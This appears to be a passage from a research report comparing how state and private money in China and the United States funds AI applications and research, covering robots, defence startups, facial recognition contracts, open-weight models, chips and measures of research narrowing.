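### Other reasons for the narrow gap

Spending by private technology companies is the most obvious alternative explanation for China's AI progress. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, close to what all of China's government funds together invested in AI firms in an average year in the decade to 2023. Not all of it pays for model development, because the data centres also serve Alibaba's cloud customers. But a company with that much equipment can train a large model without raising money from investors.

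China's AI progress also depends on skilled people. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. These trends partly reflect decades of public spending on universities. American visa policy and better pay in China could also keep researchers at home, so state money is only part of the explanation.

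Published research helps labs that are behind. Google researchers described the transformer, the design used in today's language models, in a public 2017 paper. Chinese labs have added their own methods and released many of their models, so they can study each other's work. 01.AI now runs a business on models that its former rivals gave away. Money that a state fund or hedge fund puts into one lab therefore benefits others, which makes it even harder to match results to investors.

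Labs can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Sacra, The Information reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a version of its V4.1-Flash model. Sacra notes that the report is unconfirmed. DeepSeek's terms let others train on its outputs. If distillation is widespread, some American spending also improves Chinese models, and comparing the two countries' budgets makes China look more efficient than it is.

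A lab that learns from published methods and other models' answers can follow the leaders at low cost, but it has less to copy as it gets closer. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind and never taken the lead. A shortage of advanced chips would produce the same pattern. If chips are the constraint, more state money for computing should narrow the gap, even at the prices Chinese labs pay. If Chinese labs are close mainly because they can follow, DeepSeek's new investors are funding a harder task than High-Flyer did, because there is less left to copy.

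## Which AI applications does each system fund?

Until 2023, government and private funds in China divided their money among industries in much the same way. In data from Beraja and colleagues, AI received 23 percent of government money and 21 percent of private money, and the two groups shared four of their top five industries: computers, chips and electronics; software and IT services; "technology promotion and application services"; and research and development.

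However, the industries in that comparison are broad. The software industry includes both firms that make police camera software and firms that make restaurant software, and research and development can cover almost anything. The match makes a large difference in the industries funded unlikely, but it is weak evidence about which applications are funded within each industry.

State funds lean further towards manufacturing, as Cheng and colleagues found. PitchBook analysts Tng and George (2026) found in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that government-linked investors are unusually active in AI chips, while ordinary venture firms lead in software, which needs less capital and starts earning sooner. Government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. The true number is probably higher, because a private manager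 who invests a city's money may be counted as an ordinary venture firm.

### What got money in 2025 and 2026

No single source divides both countries' AI investment by application. Stanford HAI gives separate figures for each country's investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it breaks investment down into 25 areas, such as robotics and defence, only for the whole world. American companies received 83 percent of the global total, so the breakdown mostly reflects investment in them.

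Other sources cover one country each. Tng and George sort Chinese deals by industry, which puts a developer of large language models in the same group as a maker of office software. For the United States, 克侠 cites the Chinese investment firm Jinqiu's sample of 413 rounds, worth about $54 billion, that 25 venture firms joined in the third quarter of 2026. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) gives figures from the Chinese data company ITJuzi for embodied AI, mostly robots.

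| Application | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | $1.5 billion in 2025, or 12% of private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | $163.6 billion in 2025, or 57% (Stanford HAI) |
| AI software, including language models | $4.2 billion in 2025 (Tng and George) | $10.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, in the 25 firms' rounds (克侠) |
| Chips, computers and data centres | $4.3 billion in 2025 (Tng and George) | $10.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, in the 25 firms' rounds (克侠) |
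| Robots | $13.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (Yicai) | No separate figure; $7.8 billion worldwide in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| Self-driving vehicles | No separate figure | No separate figure; $7.9 billion worldwide in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| Health, drugs and biotechnology | No separate figure | No separate figure; $27.2 billion worldwide in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| Defence | No separate figure | About $20 billion in 2026 up to October, including companies that use little AI (克侠) |

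Only the first row measures the two countries in the same way, and the robot row shows how badly the others can mislead. *China's Embodied AI Sector Sees Funding Surge* (Hu, 2026) reports that ITJuzi counted 58.7 billion yuan in funding for Chinese embodied AI in 2025. That is more than $8 billion, which exceeds Stanford HAI's total for robotics worldwide. Stanford HAI's data probably miss many Chinese deals, and ITJuzi may use a wider definition.

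The table has no row for surveillance because none of these sources has a category for it. A company that sells cameras to the police may be classified under software, hardware or data management.

### Language models, coding tools and chips

The gap in generative AI is the largest in the table. American private investors put more than half of their AI money into it in 2025, while investors in Chinese companies put in about an eighth of theirs. The Chinese share understates China's interest in language models, since Alibaba and ByteDance fund theirs from revenue. It is also out of date, because DeepSeek alone raised about $23 billion in its two 2026 rounds.

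Chinese investors have also put large sums into several model developers. Tng and George list the ten biggest Chinese AI deals from 2023 to mid-April 2026. Six went to language model developers: two to Moonshot and one each to DeepSeek, Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun. The others went to Rokid, which makes AI glasses, the electric car maker AVATR, the drug-discovery company Earendil Labs and the chip designer Moore Threads.

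No company on the list specialises in coding tools, which have attracted some of the biggest American funding rounds. The maker of Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, more than any Chinese deal on the list, and its rival Cognition raised at least $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Coding tools may attract more funding in the United States because companies there pay programmers more and are more used to paying for software, so a tool that saves an hour of a programmer's time earns more.

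Chinese venture money moved towards hardware in 2025. According to Tng and George, funding for AI software fell from $5.7 billion to $4.2 billion, while funding for computer hardware tripled to $2.7 billion and funding for chips doubled to $1.6 billion. Computers and chips together rose from about 15 percent of the total to 41 percent. The shift may be even larger, because the software figure seems to include a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025, ten months before the company is known to have taken any outside money. Without that deal, software would have drawn $3.5 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for computers and chips.

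American investors also pay for chips and data centres, but their reasons are more commercial. According to 克侠, the trading firm Jane Street invested in the chip designer Etched in July 2026, tested its chips and received the first racks in August, and then led the next funding round. Etched says it has customer contracts worth more than $1 billion. In China, a state fund may back a chip designer because the United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips, even if Chinese customers would prefer Nvidia.

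Much of the money for American data centres comes from sources other than venture capital. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, sold $3.7 billion of bonds that can convert into shares, and its competitor Lambda took out a $926 million loan. In China, Alibaba and state-owned telecoms companies pay for many data centres themselves. Venture capital figures therefore leave out a large part of the spending on computing in both countries.

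### Self-driving cars and health

Investors in China and the United States once favored the same application of AI, self-driving cars and other transport. From 2012 to 2022, investors worldwide put $147.4 billion into AI companies in this field, more than into any other industry, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Companies in the United States and China received 94 percent of it. Investors included dollar funds, yuan funds, technology companies and Chinese cities.

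Investors have since shifted from self-driving vehicles to AI infrastructure, a category in which the OECD includes model developers such as Anthropic as well as providers of computing. Infrastructure has been the largest category in the OECD's data since 2023 and drew $109.3 billion worldwide in 2025. The self-driving company Waymo is an exception, having raised one of the five biggest American rounds of early 2026.

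Health funding has been steadier but depends on outside events. According to the OECD, funding for AI companies in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology tripled from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell to $12 billion in 2023 and recovered to $20 billion in 2025. The OECD does not break this total down by country. Earendil Labs' $787 million round shows that Chinese companies can raise large sums in this field too.

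According to the OECD, AI's share of Chinese venture money had stayed fairly flat because investors were putting more into energy, raw materials and vehicles unrelated to AI. The share has since jumped. In the first quarter of 2026, AI startups received more than 110 billion of the 234.4 billion yuan that China's private equity and venture funds invested, or 47 percent, based on Zero2IPO data in OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter*. Language models and robots led the increase.

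### The state as a customer

A government can also shape a startup by buying its product. A contract brings revenue without taking any of the founders' shares, and it shows other customers that the product works. It can also give the company things that are hard to buy, such as records that only the government holds.

Beraja and colleagues estimate Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year, a little under a third of what government funds invested in AI firms annually, on average, in the decade to 2023. The American federal government spent about $1.7 billion a year on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The American figure excludes state and city spending, whereas much of China's buying is local, so the real gap is smaller than three to one.

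The best evidence on the effects of such contracts comes from facial recognition, the most successful Chinese AI industry of the 2010s. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. Among nearly 3 million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they found 28,023 in which the police or another public security body hired one of these companies. Only 1,095 of the companies won such a contract.

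A facial recognition company needs huge numbers of images, including many of the same face from different angles, and the police have them. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The company that built it could use those images to improve its software, then sell a version to shops that want to track customers.

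But a police contract also brings cash, prestige and political connections, any of which could help a company develop more products. To isolate the effect of data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared data-rich contracts, where the local government had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median place with a contract, with data-scarce ones, where it had bought fewer. They measured how much each company's output changed after its first police contract. Suppose companies with data-scarce contracts go from three commercial products to seven, and those with data-rich contracts go from three to nine. Both groups gained cash and connections, so the extra two products are probably due to the data.

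Companies with data-rich contracts produced about two more commercial products over three years than the comparison group. They also wrote more software for the government, so work for the police did not crowd out their other work. Before the contracts, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. The researchers tested whether data-rich contracts simply gave companies better access to capital, customers or local officials, and found that these didn't explain the difference.

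The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not observe the data transfers but inferred them from the number of cameras. They also used a machine learning model to sort software into commercial and government products, and it matched human judgment only 72 percent of the time. Random errors in this sorting would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The researchers counted products, not sales, although companies with more products tended to be worth more. In a 2021 discussion of the study, the economist Bombardini said it and a companion paper were the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important benefits for commercial AI.

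*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion paper by the same three economists and Andrew Kao, matches purchases of facial recognition with records of local protests and other unrest. After unrest, local governments bought more of the technology, and places that had bought more of it then had less unrest. The companies that won these contracts developed more software for both government and commercial customers and were more likely to export. The government's efforts to control protests therefore helped build a commercial industry, though that may not have been its aim.

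Both studies describe an earlier generation of AI, and their results may not apply to language models. Police cameras were an excellent source of face images, but language models learn mostly from text, much of it public. Robotics is more similar to facial recognition, because developers lack data on how machines should move and handle objects, and large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei now coordinate such data for startups.

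### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the clearest current example of Chinese officials promoting an AI application. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 lists embodied AI as a priority, and a policy on AI in manufacturing aims to double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids. Shanghai has its own plan for the industry. The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund can invest in robot startups, and the national AI fund has already backed the robot maker Deep Robotics.

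In the first half of 2026, Chinese embodied AI (robotics) companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai. Chinese AI companies as a whole raised just over 300 billion yuan in the same period, according to ITJuzi data reported in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026). Robotics companies therefore received up to 31 percent of the total.

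Robots' share is uncertain. NextFin News' *With 46 Billion Yuan Pouring into China's Embodied Intelligence Sector in YTD2026* (2026) reports only about half as much robot funding for nearly the same period, which would cut their share to around 15 percent. By its count, the top 20 companies received about 70 percent of the money. When the robot startup Qianxun raised 1.5 billion yuan in June, a partner at a dollar fund shared the news with the comment "Can't afford to play", then deleted the post.

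Private investors are as eager as officials. Hu says they would rather invest and be wrong than miss out. It is hard to tell how many would have invested without the state's plans, because they have reason to expect subsidies, customers and an easier listing when the state makes a field a priority.

Humanoid robots are not yet good enough to justify the excitement. China built 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots. Most of the humanoids went to training centres, research laboratories and trials in warehouses and factories. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, says they are only half as efficient as people in factories.

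MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, of the highest price at which a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A factory worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year, and a company wants its money back within two years, so the limit is 160,000 yuan. The average humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The calculation assumes that a robot does all of one worker's job. If it does half, the limit falls to 80,000 yuan unless the robot also works at night.

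If few factories can justify buying a humanoid, many early customers must have other reasons to buy. Governments set up some of the training centres and subsidise some of the purchases. As in facial recognition, the state is a customer as well as an investor. But the police wanted facial recognition for their own work, whereas officials are buying humanoids largely to help the industry grow, so their purchases are weaker evidence that the product is useful.

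American humanoid companies are at an earlier stage of production than Chinese ones. Figure AI tested a robot on a BMW production line in South Carolina for 11 months, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, while the Chinese maker AgiBot has built about 10,000 robots. American investors have focused more on software. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, raised $600 million in November 2025 at a $5.6 billion valuation. Chinese companies are strong in motors, batteries and sensors, partly because of the electric car industry, but most of the major ones use Nvidia's chips and software.

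About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, according to the National Development and Reform Commission. In November 2025 its spokesperson warned that too many similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research. MERICS describes companies already in a price war and losing money. The warning is awkward for the central government, which had told every province in its own plans that robots were a priority.

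### Defence startups in the United States

The American government has more influence over venture money in defence than in any other AI application. According to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by 克侠, defence technology companies in NATO and allied countries raised $27.1 billion in 2026 up to October, 1.9 times as much as in all of 2025. American companies received 75 percent of this, or about $20 billion, which is roughly 4 percent of what all American startups raised in the first nine months of the year.

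A few companies account for much of the defence funding. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, raised $5 billion in May at a valuation of $61 billion. Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft without a pilot, raised $1.5 billion twice within a year. In the third quarter, defence was the second-largest category in Jinqiu's sample, behind computing and ahead of business software.

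Almost all of this money is private, and no official picks the companies. But a maker of military drones has one main customer at home, the Defense Department, and usually needs the government's permission to sell abroad. An investor who values Anduril at $61 billion is therefore predicting what the department will buy. If the department shifts its budget from crewed aircraft to drones, venture funds will look for drone companies.

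Traditional defence contractors develop most weapons with government money. Startups like Anduril often develop a product with their investors' money first and then try to sell it. This moves some of the risk from taxpayers to investors and lets a company begin before officials have agreed on what they want. Investors must believe that a large order will come, since a prototype the military rejects may have no other buyer.

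A single Anduril funding round was about three times the federal government's average yearly spending on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Investors must be counting on much larger sales, probably from weapons budgets that aren't included in the AI figures.

No comparable figure exists for China, where state-owned groups make most of the weapons. MERICS reports that many Chinese robot companies try to avoid military uses, but may find this difficult because national policy encourages civilian technology companies to work with the armed forces. Unlike American defence startups, which have good reason to publicise their funding, Chinese ones may have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of data doesn't show that Chinese investors avoid defence.

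### Do investors or economies cause the differences?

China may fund more robot startups simply because it has more factories. In 2025 Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots, 59 percent of the world's total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In 2024 the figures were 295,000 and about 34,200. A Chinese robot startup therefore has a far larger home market than an American one, whoever its investors are.

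China installed more robots than the United States in 2024, but the two countries added them at similar rates relative to their manufacturing workforces. Chinese factories added about 25 robots for every 10,000 workers, and American factories added about 27. China had about 2 million industrial robots in use at the latest count, and Computer & Automation gives a density of 166 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, which implies a workforce of about 120 million. The United States has roughly 12.8 million manufacturing workers.

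Even so, the economy may not explain everything. Chinese factory workers cost much less than American ones, so companies gain less by replacing them with robots. If only wages mattered, China would install far fewer robots per worker than the United States. It doesn't, partly because of its mix of industries. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery, which use many robots everywhere, accounted for about 72 percent of Chinese installations in 2025, based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Cheaper robots could also contribute, since Chinese makers now supply 55 percent of the market.

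The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits the rise in installations to China's national robotics strategy, which began about ten years ago. But the federation represents the robot industry, which benefits from such strategies. The timing alone also doesn't prove that the strategy caused the rise. Most industrial robots are fixed machines that do one task, so demand for them is only a rough guide to demand for the humanoids that investors are now backing.

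Policy affects investment more clearly when it restricts an application. Tng and George found that social and platform software, which received a significant share of Chinese AI software investment before 2020, has largely disappeared from recent deals. The decline came around the time of the government's actions against internet companies. Investors without state money could also conclude that consumer platforms had become risky.

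Comparing state and private investors within China could show how much ownership affects what they fund, because both face the same economy. Beraja and colleagues' comparison suggests that ownership matters little, at least for broad industries. But Isabelle Zhang found in interviews that private funds move towards the state's priorities to get later funding and approvals, so their choices don't show what they would fund without the state. The comparison is also getting harder to make, because the state supplies more than 90 percent of new capital and few Chinese funds still invest only private money.

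## How does the source of money steer AI research?

Venture funds mostly pay for products. A company that pays for research may also benefit its rivals, because they can use the resulting methods and findings. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and the Chinese labs later built their chatbots on it. A lab that trains a new AI model is often doing research and building a product at the same time. Still, the organisations that fund most AI papers are not the ones that fund the leading models.

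### Who pays for AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded papers at ten top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Government agencies and non-profits funded 51 percent of the papers and companies funded 10 percent, while 39 percent named no funder. The company share is probably too low, since a Google engineer who writes a paper at work has no grant to acknowledge. Twelve percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or non-profit money. This may be because companies fund better work, or because they pick researchers who are already successful.

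Government institutions produced 25.1 percent of China's AI research, and companies produced 24.6 percent of America's, according to Stanford HAI figures in CIW. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main public funder of basic research in China, and its closest American counterpart is the National Science Foundation (NSF).

| Public research money, all sciences unless stated | Amount | Change |
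|---|---|---|
| NSFC's science fund, 2026 | 41.9 billion yuan ($6.2 billion) | Up 6% on 2025 |
| China's special basic research projects, 2026 | 22.8 billion yuan | Up 44% |
| China's other basic research, 2026 | 20.5 billion yuan | Up 50% |
| NSF, 2026 | $8.75 billion | Down 1% |
| NSF, 2027, as the administration proposed | $3.96 billion | Down 55% |
| NSF's computer science directorate, 2027 proposal | $346 million | Down 63% on 2025 |

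The Chinese figures come from CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, and the American ones from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The request is only a proposal. For 2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress gave it more than twice that. The number of grants NSF made fell 21 percent in fiscal year 2025, to 8,377, according to the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE, 2026).

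The FY 2026 budget proposal favours AI over other subjects. NSF would spend $655 million on AI, slightly more than the $636 million it spent in 2024, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from 7 percent to about 17 percent, while the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences would get nothing. However, a budget analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted in Scientific American, says NSF's basic AI research would fall by 32 percent. If both figures covered the same spending, NSF would now be spending about $960 million on AI, roughly 50 percent more than in 2024. Either its AI spending has jumped or the two figures cover different spending. The administration also wants the defence and energy departments to spend more on applied AI research.

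China also has state-backed institutes outside the science agencies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence began in 2018 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 it released WuDao 2.0, one of the largest models of its time. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led that work, co-founded Zhipu, so part of Zhipu's early research took place in a public institute. The Shanghai government backs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops its own open models. NSFC's budget doesn't include the money cities give such institutes, so the table understates China's public spending.

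Even so, companies have far more to spend. Alibaba plans to spend about 127 billion yuan a year on cloud and AI infrastructure, while the three Chinese lines in the table total 85 billion yuan and cover all sciences.

### Why investors leave some research unfunded

Investors fund research only if they can keep enough of the gain. Suppose a better reliability test for AI models would cost $10 million to develop and save users $100 million, but the developer could collect only $5 million from them. No investor would fund it, although its benefit is ten times its cost. Venture funds have a similar problem with research that takes longer to pay off than the fund lasts.

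Competition can also narrow research. Suppose two labs can each work on a problem worth $100 million or on one worth $40 million, and either lab could solve either problem alone. If both choose the bigger problem, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 million, which is more than $40 million. So both choose it, and nobody solves the smaller one. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews several economic models with this kind of result. In one, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers keep improving the dominant technology even though society would gain from continued work on an alternative.

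A public agency doesn't have to sell the results of research, so it can fund problems that companies neglect. But officials can be as prone to fashion as investors. Applicants to one NSFC programme on AI methods must state which of the official research directions their project fits. In China's national programme on brain science and brain-inspired research, the sponsor typically funds only one project per direction, according to NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026). A programme like this can add subjects that companies ignore, but it usually relies on a single team for each one.

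### Open and closed models

The most visible difference between the two countries is that Chinese labs usually release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Zhang Weilan's *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Both reports come from Chinese state media, but their figures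 come from Hugging Face. Automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use it.

China's government favours open-source AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan names "open-source and open" as one of its basic principles, and although officials blocked the sale of Manus to Meta, they have let labs give their models to foreigners for free. But state shareholders don't explain why labs release their models, because DeepSeek released its best-known ones while a hedge fund was its only backer, and Alibaba pays for Qwen from its own revenue.

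A commercial explanation fits better. A lab that is a few months behind the leaders can't charge what they charge, but it can win users by giving its model away. Foreign companies that would not send their data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own machines. The lab still earns money by running the model for customers who don't want to do it themselves. Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and charges overseas users $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), according to Zhang Yiyi's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expects the strategy to take market share, and possibly revenue, from closed American models.

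If market position explains the difference in openness, labs in the same country should also differ, and they do. ByteDance had the top-ranked Chinese model in March 2026 and kept it closed. In the United States, Google sells its strongest models and gives away smaller ones. Nvidia, which gains when people run any model on its chips, has put $77 million into an open-model project for science led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The National Science Foundation added $75 million, so American public money supports openness too.

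Who controls a lab may matter more than who invests in it. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek's managers told investors that research would come before early sales, and that Liang promised in at least one meeting to keep the models open. Liang could make that promise because the private investors had no votes. A founder whose venture investors had a veto might not have been able to.

### Efficient training and scarce chips

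Chinese labs have published many ways to get more out of limited computing power. Most of their large models use a "mixture of experts", a design that splits a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 95 billion of them, about 4 percent, at a time. Moonshot says its design and training methods raised computing efficiency by 250 percent, which would mean 3.5 times as much output from the same chips. Xinhua, which reported the claim, did not say what the increase was measured against.

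Scarce chips seem to explain Chinese labs' efforts to economise better than pressure from state investors does. American export controls affect every Chinese lab, whoever owns it, while DeepSeek and Moonshot developed their methods mainly with private money. Scarcity isn't the only reason to economise, though. Google had plenty of chips in 2017, when its researchers showed that a mixture of experts worked well in very large language models. The design was still useful because it makes larger models affordable.

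Governments helped cause the chip shortage. The United States restricted chip exports, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. Both governments influenced research as regulators, without owning any part of the labs.

### Adapting models to Huawei's chips

Most AI researchers write programs for Nvidia's chips and the software that comes with them. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to replace the routines that do its basic calculations and often change how it divides work among chips. DeepSeek reportedly did this for its V4 models. Anyone who downloads an open model can use its Huawei version, which supports Angela Zhang's argument in The Wire China that such work helps spread Chinese chips.

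DeepSeek reportedly adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which is easier than training a model on them. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. A lab might therefore train on Nvidia's chips and serve its Chinese customers with Huawei's, which would be consistent with DeepSeek's continued demand for both.

DeepSeek did this work before it had a state shareholder, and it had a good reason of its own, because a lab that depends on Nvidia could lose its supply. State influence is also hard to separate from other motives at Zhipu, which has city investors and said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei's chips. Zhipu was the company most open to influence from state investors, but it also had the least access to Nvidia's chips, since the United States had put it on its export blacklist a year earlier.

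A switch to different chips could change what researchers study. Klinger and colleagues cite the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the machines available. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were decades old when chips designed for video games made them practical. If many Chinese researchers work on Huawei's machines, they might return to methods that run badly on Nvidia's chips but better on Huawei's.

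### Robots and brain-inspired AI

Chinese agencies also fund alternatives to ever larger language models. According to CSET's translators, who introduce NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), the Chinese government supports several approaches to AI, including brain-inspired and cognitive models. NSFC designed the programme around the weaknesses of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The weaknesses NSFC lists are poor reliability, decisions that are hard to explain, and a need for large amounts of data.

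The guide's research directions include artificial neurons that save energy the way biological neurons do, systems that learn through their own perception and action, as robots must, and systems that combine logical rules with deep learning to prove theorems. But the guide also covers language models. One large project is to separate a model's memory from its reasoning and to train a test version with at least 7 billion parameters, which is 1/400 the size of Kimi K3.

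NSFC planned only about 15 grants of 400,000 yuan, six of 3 million and three of 8 million to 12 million, a total of 48 million to 60 million yuan for work lasting three or four years. DeepSeek spent about that much on infrastructure every day in the first seven months of 2026. Other programmes also provide money, including national ones on brain science and next-generation AI, but a team on an NSFC grant can only show that an idea works at a small scale.

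Newer calls for proposals lean towards what companies already favour. Many projects in NSFC's March 2026 call on AI for science use generative AI, in fields such as fusion energy, according to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026). Individual grants are again modest.

Alternatives also attract funding outside state-directed systems. DARPA paid for much of IBM's work on brain-like chips in the early 2010s, and American venture funds back general-purpose models for robots. China's factories and robot makers also give its researchers a practical reason to study robots, whatever officials prefer. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that Chinese public money sustains research on some unfashionable ideas. It doesn't show that China has bet on a different route to advanced AI, since its companies spend vastly more on language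 models.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Researchers measure the variety of research by sorting papers into topics and checking how evenly the papers are spread. One measure is the chance that two papers picked at random share a topic. If ten topics each have a tenth of the papers, the chance is 10 percent. If one topic grows to half of the papers and the other nine share the rest equally, the chance rises to about 28 percent.

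Klinger and colleagues applied this and other measures to AI papers in a large public archive, up to August 2020. Variety grew strongly after 2012, then stalled from 2017 by most measures. They also repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers published after 2015, and the samples involving companies were less varied by every measure. Companies favoured recommendation systems, advertising and computing hardware, while other researchers did more work on health and on the ethics and law of AI.

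Company ownership explains narrow research less well than those samples suggest. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, allowing for how many papers each had published. In 13 of 18 versions of the test, the difference between companies and other organisations could easily have been due to chance. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although these estimates are imprecise. Rich institutions that can afford large experiments, or that work closely with companies, may choose the same topics whether or not they have shareholders.

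Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, also found that academic teams covered more topics than company teams, in a study of about 9,300 papers with published code. Mixed teams resembled company teams. Company partners may pull academics towards their interests, or companies may choose academics who already share those interests.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences before and after ChatGPT's release. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19 percent of the total. Because the conferences grew so fast, papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Research became more concentrated on language models, much as American funding became more concentrated in megadeals while smaller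 rounds held steady. Khanbayov and Kurban don't attribute the change to money.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers became more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers stayed as varied as before.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Papers became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012 and less evenly spread after that. They see this as agreeing with Klinger and colleagues, although that study found variety still growing until 2017. The archive that Klinger and colleagues studied took in many newcomers and applications from other sciences after 2012, while AI's own journals and conferences may have been narrowing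 already.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the United States specialised in a wide range of topics, especially language and robotics, while China specialised mainly in computer vision and older statistical methods. China already specialised in vision in the 2000s, before guidance funds were large and police contracts helped its facial recognition companies. State venture funds therefore didn't create that strength, though public money may have reinforced it. Countries generally moved into topics close to those they already knew, so past skills could explain some of what looks like the effect of funding.

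AI patents in China and the United States differ less than the two countries' funding systems do. In 2023, China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States granted 48,197, about a fifth of all patents in each country. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), the two countries' patents were spread across seven fields in similar proportions, and the main difference was that the United States led in language processing. But patents are a poor guide to open-ended research, because companies seek them for things they expect to sell.

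Research on safety, bias and explaining what models do is likely to be especially sensitive to who funds it, since much of the benefit goes to people other than the funders. In 2025 Chinese researchers published 812 such papers at selected conferences and American researchers published 394, according to CIW. In 2024 American researchers led by 788 to 322. Funding rarely changes that quickly, so the reversal may partly result from how Stanford HAI chose and counted the papers.

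### How to isolate the effect of money

To separate the effect of investors from that of chips, researchers would need labs with different investors but the same access to computing. Moonshot and Zhipu are both in Beijing and have founders from Tsinghua, but the American blacklist affects only Zhipu, so their access to chips may differ. Following one lab over time is more promising. DeepSeek's papers from before and after June 2026 could show whether its topics shifted once state investors arrived, but its budget grew enormously at the same time, so the larger budget could also explain a shift. A convincing study would follow many labs, record which chips each could use, and compare those that gained a state investor with those that raised similar sums from private ones.

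Grants are easier to study than shareholdings. Agencies rank proposals, and those just above the cut-off are usually about as good as those just below it. If the narrow winners later work on more unusual topics than the narrow losers, the grant is probably the reason. To make this comparison, researchers would need NSF and NSFC to share their rejected applications.

If Congress accepted the proposed American cuts, they would provide another test of the theory. NSF's computer science budget would fall by almost two thirds while company spending continued to grow. Topics that depend on NSF grants should then shrink relative to those that companies also support. If they didn't, NSF's grants would have mattered less to the variety of AI research than the theory predicts.

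## What happens when the bets fail?

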